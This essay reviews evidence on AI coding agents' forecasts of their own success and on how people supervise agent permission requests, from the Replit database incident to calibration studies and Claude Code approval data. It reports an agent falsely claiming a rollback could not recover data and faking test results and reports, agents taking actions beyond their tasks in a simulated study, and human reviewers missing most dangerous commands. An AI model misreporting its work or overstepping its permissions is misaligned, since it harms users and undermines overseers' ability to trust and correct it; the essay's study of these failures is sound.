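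SaaStr says the agent's false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on it. He would presumably have restored the data at once if the agent had answered correctly, and he might have checked Replit's documentation if it had given no answer. According to The Stack, that documentation already explained that a rollback included database changes. The wrong forecast therefore probably delayed the recovery compared with either a correct answer or none, though the evidence is mostly Lemkin's own account.

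He already had reasons to doubt the agent. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his earlier complaint that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and had lied about a test. But those falsehoods made the agent's work look better than it was. He may have found an admission of irreparable damage easier to believe because people don't expect a product to exaggerate its own failures.

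Lemkin also had little to lose by trying the rollback. Suppose it would have erased an hour of his recent work, and the lost data was worth 100 hours of work. The rollback was then worth trying if it had more than a 1% chance of success. Even a well-calibrated forecast that it was 95% likely to fail would have been a bad reason to give up.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", so it had stated as fact something it had no good way of knowing. Replit refunded Lemkin, started separating development databases from live ones and gave the agent its documentation. The correct answer about rollbacks has since changed. Replit now says that a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user chooses otherwise, and that restoring a production database requires a separate procedure. An agent that had learned from Lemkin's case that rollbacks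 restore live data would now overstate what a rollback restores.

### Forecasts before the work starts

Before assigning a task, a developer could ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked GPT, Claude and Llama models this question about 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success before attempting a task, and separately tried to solve it. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model that reasons first could solve the whole task before giving its forecast.

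Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

A second experiment tested whether the models acted sensibly on their forecasts. Each was offered nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar, so with a chance of success p,

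$$\text{expected profit} = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

A model that maximizes average profit should accept a contract whenever its estimated chance of success is above 50%. If it estimates 80% when the true chance is 40%, its expected profit is 60 cents, but it loses 20 cents on average. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore break even, while accepting only those the model would complete successfully would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

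The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but they did badly because those estimates were too optimistic. A developer who trusts the agent's 80% estimate would make the same mistake, even if she had carefully worked out her own threshold for approval.

Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of what it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost nothing. Sonnet 3.5's stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it mostly became more cautious about acting on them. Someone who read only the probabilities would have missed most of the improvement.

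The newest of these comparisons, from October 2026, also asked for a forecast before any work began. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave two small models and a much larger one, GLM-5.2, nothing but the description of each task, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. They compared the forecasts with the models' success rates on two benchmarks. The last column adds each gap to the success rate:

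| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Overconfidence (points) | Implied average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, easier tasks | 72.8% | 13 | About 86% |
| Tmax-9B, easier tasks | 55.1% | 22 | About 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, easier tasks | 42.0% | 38 | About 80% |
| GLM-5.2, harder tasks | 62.3% | 15 | About 77% |
| Tmax-9B, harder tasks | 31.5% | 24 | About 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harder tasks | 21.6% | 41 | About 63% |

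On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2's success rate was about 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its forecasts were only about six points higher. A developer comparing their forecasts might pick the smaller Qwen3.5-9B because it's cheaper. For one task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier tasks, against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. If the researchers scored single attempts, forecasting GLM-5.2's overall success rate for every task would have scored about 0.20, slightly better than the model's own forecasts.

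### Forecasts during and after the work

AI agents' forecasts of their own success mostly don't improve during a task, even though the agents learn more about it. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair real software and asked for a new probability of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

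In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model, assess the first agent's work on 100 difficult repairs. The repairs usually involved several files. The second agent could read the code but not change it. Some assessors saw the task before work began, some saw the work when it was a quarter, half or three-quarters done, and others saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

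| Model | Actual success | Forecast at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro's 77% was thus a judgment on completed work. Its average forecast before the work began was 99%.

The right-hand columns show how much the answer depends on when someone asks. A manager who wants at least an even chance of success and goes by Claude Opus 4.5's averages would cancel the work halfway through, but would accept the finished patch if she waited for it. The drop in the middle columns wasn't a useful warning, because confidence fell about as much for repairs that succeeded as for those that failed.

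Reviewing agents seem to give higher probabilities of success when code looks plausible. Before one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the task might require a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. Another agent saw the finished patch, found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving a probability, the share of failed patches rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%.

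Whether recalibration helps depends on how a developer uses the probabilities. Suppose checking a patch takes her an hour and releasing a bad one loses her five. She should skip the check only if the patch is more than 80% likely to be correct. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's probabilities cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was still only 0.58, which means the probabilities were only slightly better than chance at separating correct patches from incorrect ones. Most of the rescaled probabilities would therefore lie fairly near the overall success rate of 35%, and she would check nearly every patch. That would be better than trusting the original probabilities, but it would save her almost no time.

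None of these three studies tested the latest frontier agents, such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as built for long-running work. Their gaps could be smaller, but newer evidence from other fields, such as GPT-6 Sol's results on medical examination questions, isn't encouraging. The size of a gap depends on the tasks, so the 55-point gap for Gemini 3 Pro and the 13-point gap for GLM-5.2 don't show which model is the better forecaster.

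### People who approve each action

Most permission requests name an action, such as deleting a file, but give no probability. The user has to judge whether the action is safe and whether it fits what she asked for.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of handling such requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

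One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the group to decide, including all seven that went too far. The third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
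|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. Their rate was about 20 points lower than the first group's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between their rate and that of automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

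The rules themselves did little damage, since only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved so many, but having written a rule may have made them feel that the system was already protecting them.

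Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned task didn't require it, but people can welcome help they didn't ask for. Participants in every group nearly always let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The groups still differ on the other six actions, with approval rates of 32% for people asked to approve every action, 40% with automated review and 61% under standing rules.

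A better test is whether people's decisions matched what they had wanted beforehand. Participants judged two examples in each category before the simulation, and about three-quarters of later decisions in the first two groups matched those judgments. People with standing rules did no better on this measure than those with automated review. Letting an agent read one's bank transactions is consent as well as a software permission, and people apparently agreed to it in some cases where they had earlier preferred not to.

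The setting was artificial. Participants spent about 11 minutes on the study, and no real money or messages were at risk. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, so that group could have been different from the start. The experiment measures how people supervise an agent, but no one saw a forecast, so it doesn't measure how they respond to the agent's confidence.

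### Software developers' own accounts

Professionals report more caution, at least about dangerous requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than write. One interviewee asks the reason for a deletion an agent requests and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally.

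Fewer than half of survey respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true share who read carefully is probably lower.

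In the survey, 62.6% of practitioners doubted whether agents had done what they claimed, and 73.9% reviewed the changes by hand. Lemkin's agent could have misled someone who reviews changes by hand only until they checked its work. In the same survey, 39.1% used a second tool or agent to check the work, which may give less protection than it seems to. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict in advance whether an agent would pass or fail the same tasks, all three agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

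### What a high approval rate means

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

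That qualification matters, because a careful person and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts deserve refusal:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts approved | 970 of 970 | 941 of 970 |
| Harmful prompts approved | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The careful reviewer makes no mistakes, while the careless one refuses at random and approves almost all the harmful requests. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a 97% approval rate would mean that people were refusing at least 29 safe requests of every 1,000, which is closer to under-reliance. Measuring over-reliance therefore requires knowing which requests were wrong.

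Anthropic reportedly tested whether people catch dangerous commands by deliberately inserting some for them to review. According to Hyrax, a website that covered the change to auto mode, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Hightower (2026) gives the same overall percentages.

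This is much stronger evidence of over-reliance than the 97%, and the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue. But Anthropic used the results to justify letting its own software approve actions by default, so independent researchers should repeat the test. The classifier's 89% should also be reported with the share of safe commands it blocked, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

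Users refuse more often when they see a larger piece of the work. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Some of those refusals are surely matters of taste, but they show that people don't approve everything by habit. Users can compare a plan's purpose with their own, which is harder to do with a single command that may mean little without the ones before it.

Rare mistakes can do enough damage to make reading each prompt worthwhile, even when a thousand harmless approvals make clicking through seem reasonable. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds and would reliably reveal a command that destroys 100 hours of work, reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a command is above one in 36,000. A thousand safe prompts aren't enough to rule out a risk that small. Reviewers may still get tired, which is the best argument for showing them fewer and more important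 requests.

Developers are already moving away from approving each action. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Since 14 August 2026, automated review has been the default for new sessions on several Anthropic subscription plans. Under that default, users mainly decide whether to accept a plan at the start and the finished work at the end. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents reviewing finished work gave bad patches high marks.

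### Forecasts in decisions to release a model

A company deciding whether to release a new AI model could ask that model, or another, how likely the release is to cause serious harm. The incidents and studies described here include no release based on such a forecast. Lemkin's complaint that the agent lied about a test comes closest, since developers use tests to decide whether software is ready. But he was building an app, and he doesn't say that he deployed anything because of the false result.

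Showing that an AI's forecast changed a release decision would require the same kind of evidence as in the medical and court cases. The most important evidence would be a recommendation that the company's own engineers wrote before they saw the forecast.

A forecast of whether a model will do harm if released would be harder to check than a coding agent's forecast of whether its patch works. Kaddour and colleagues could run a patch's tests and learn straight away whether it worked. But a released model may take months to do harm, and a withheld one does none whether or not the forecast was right.
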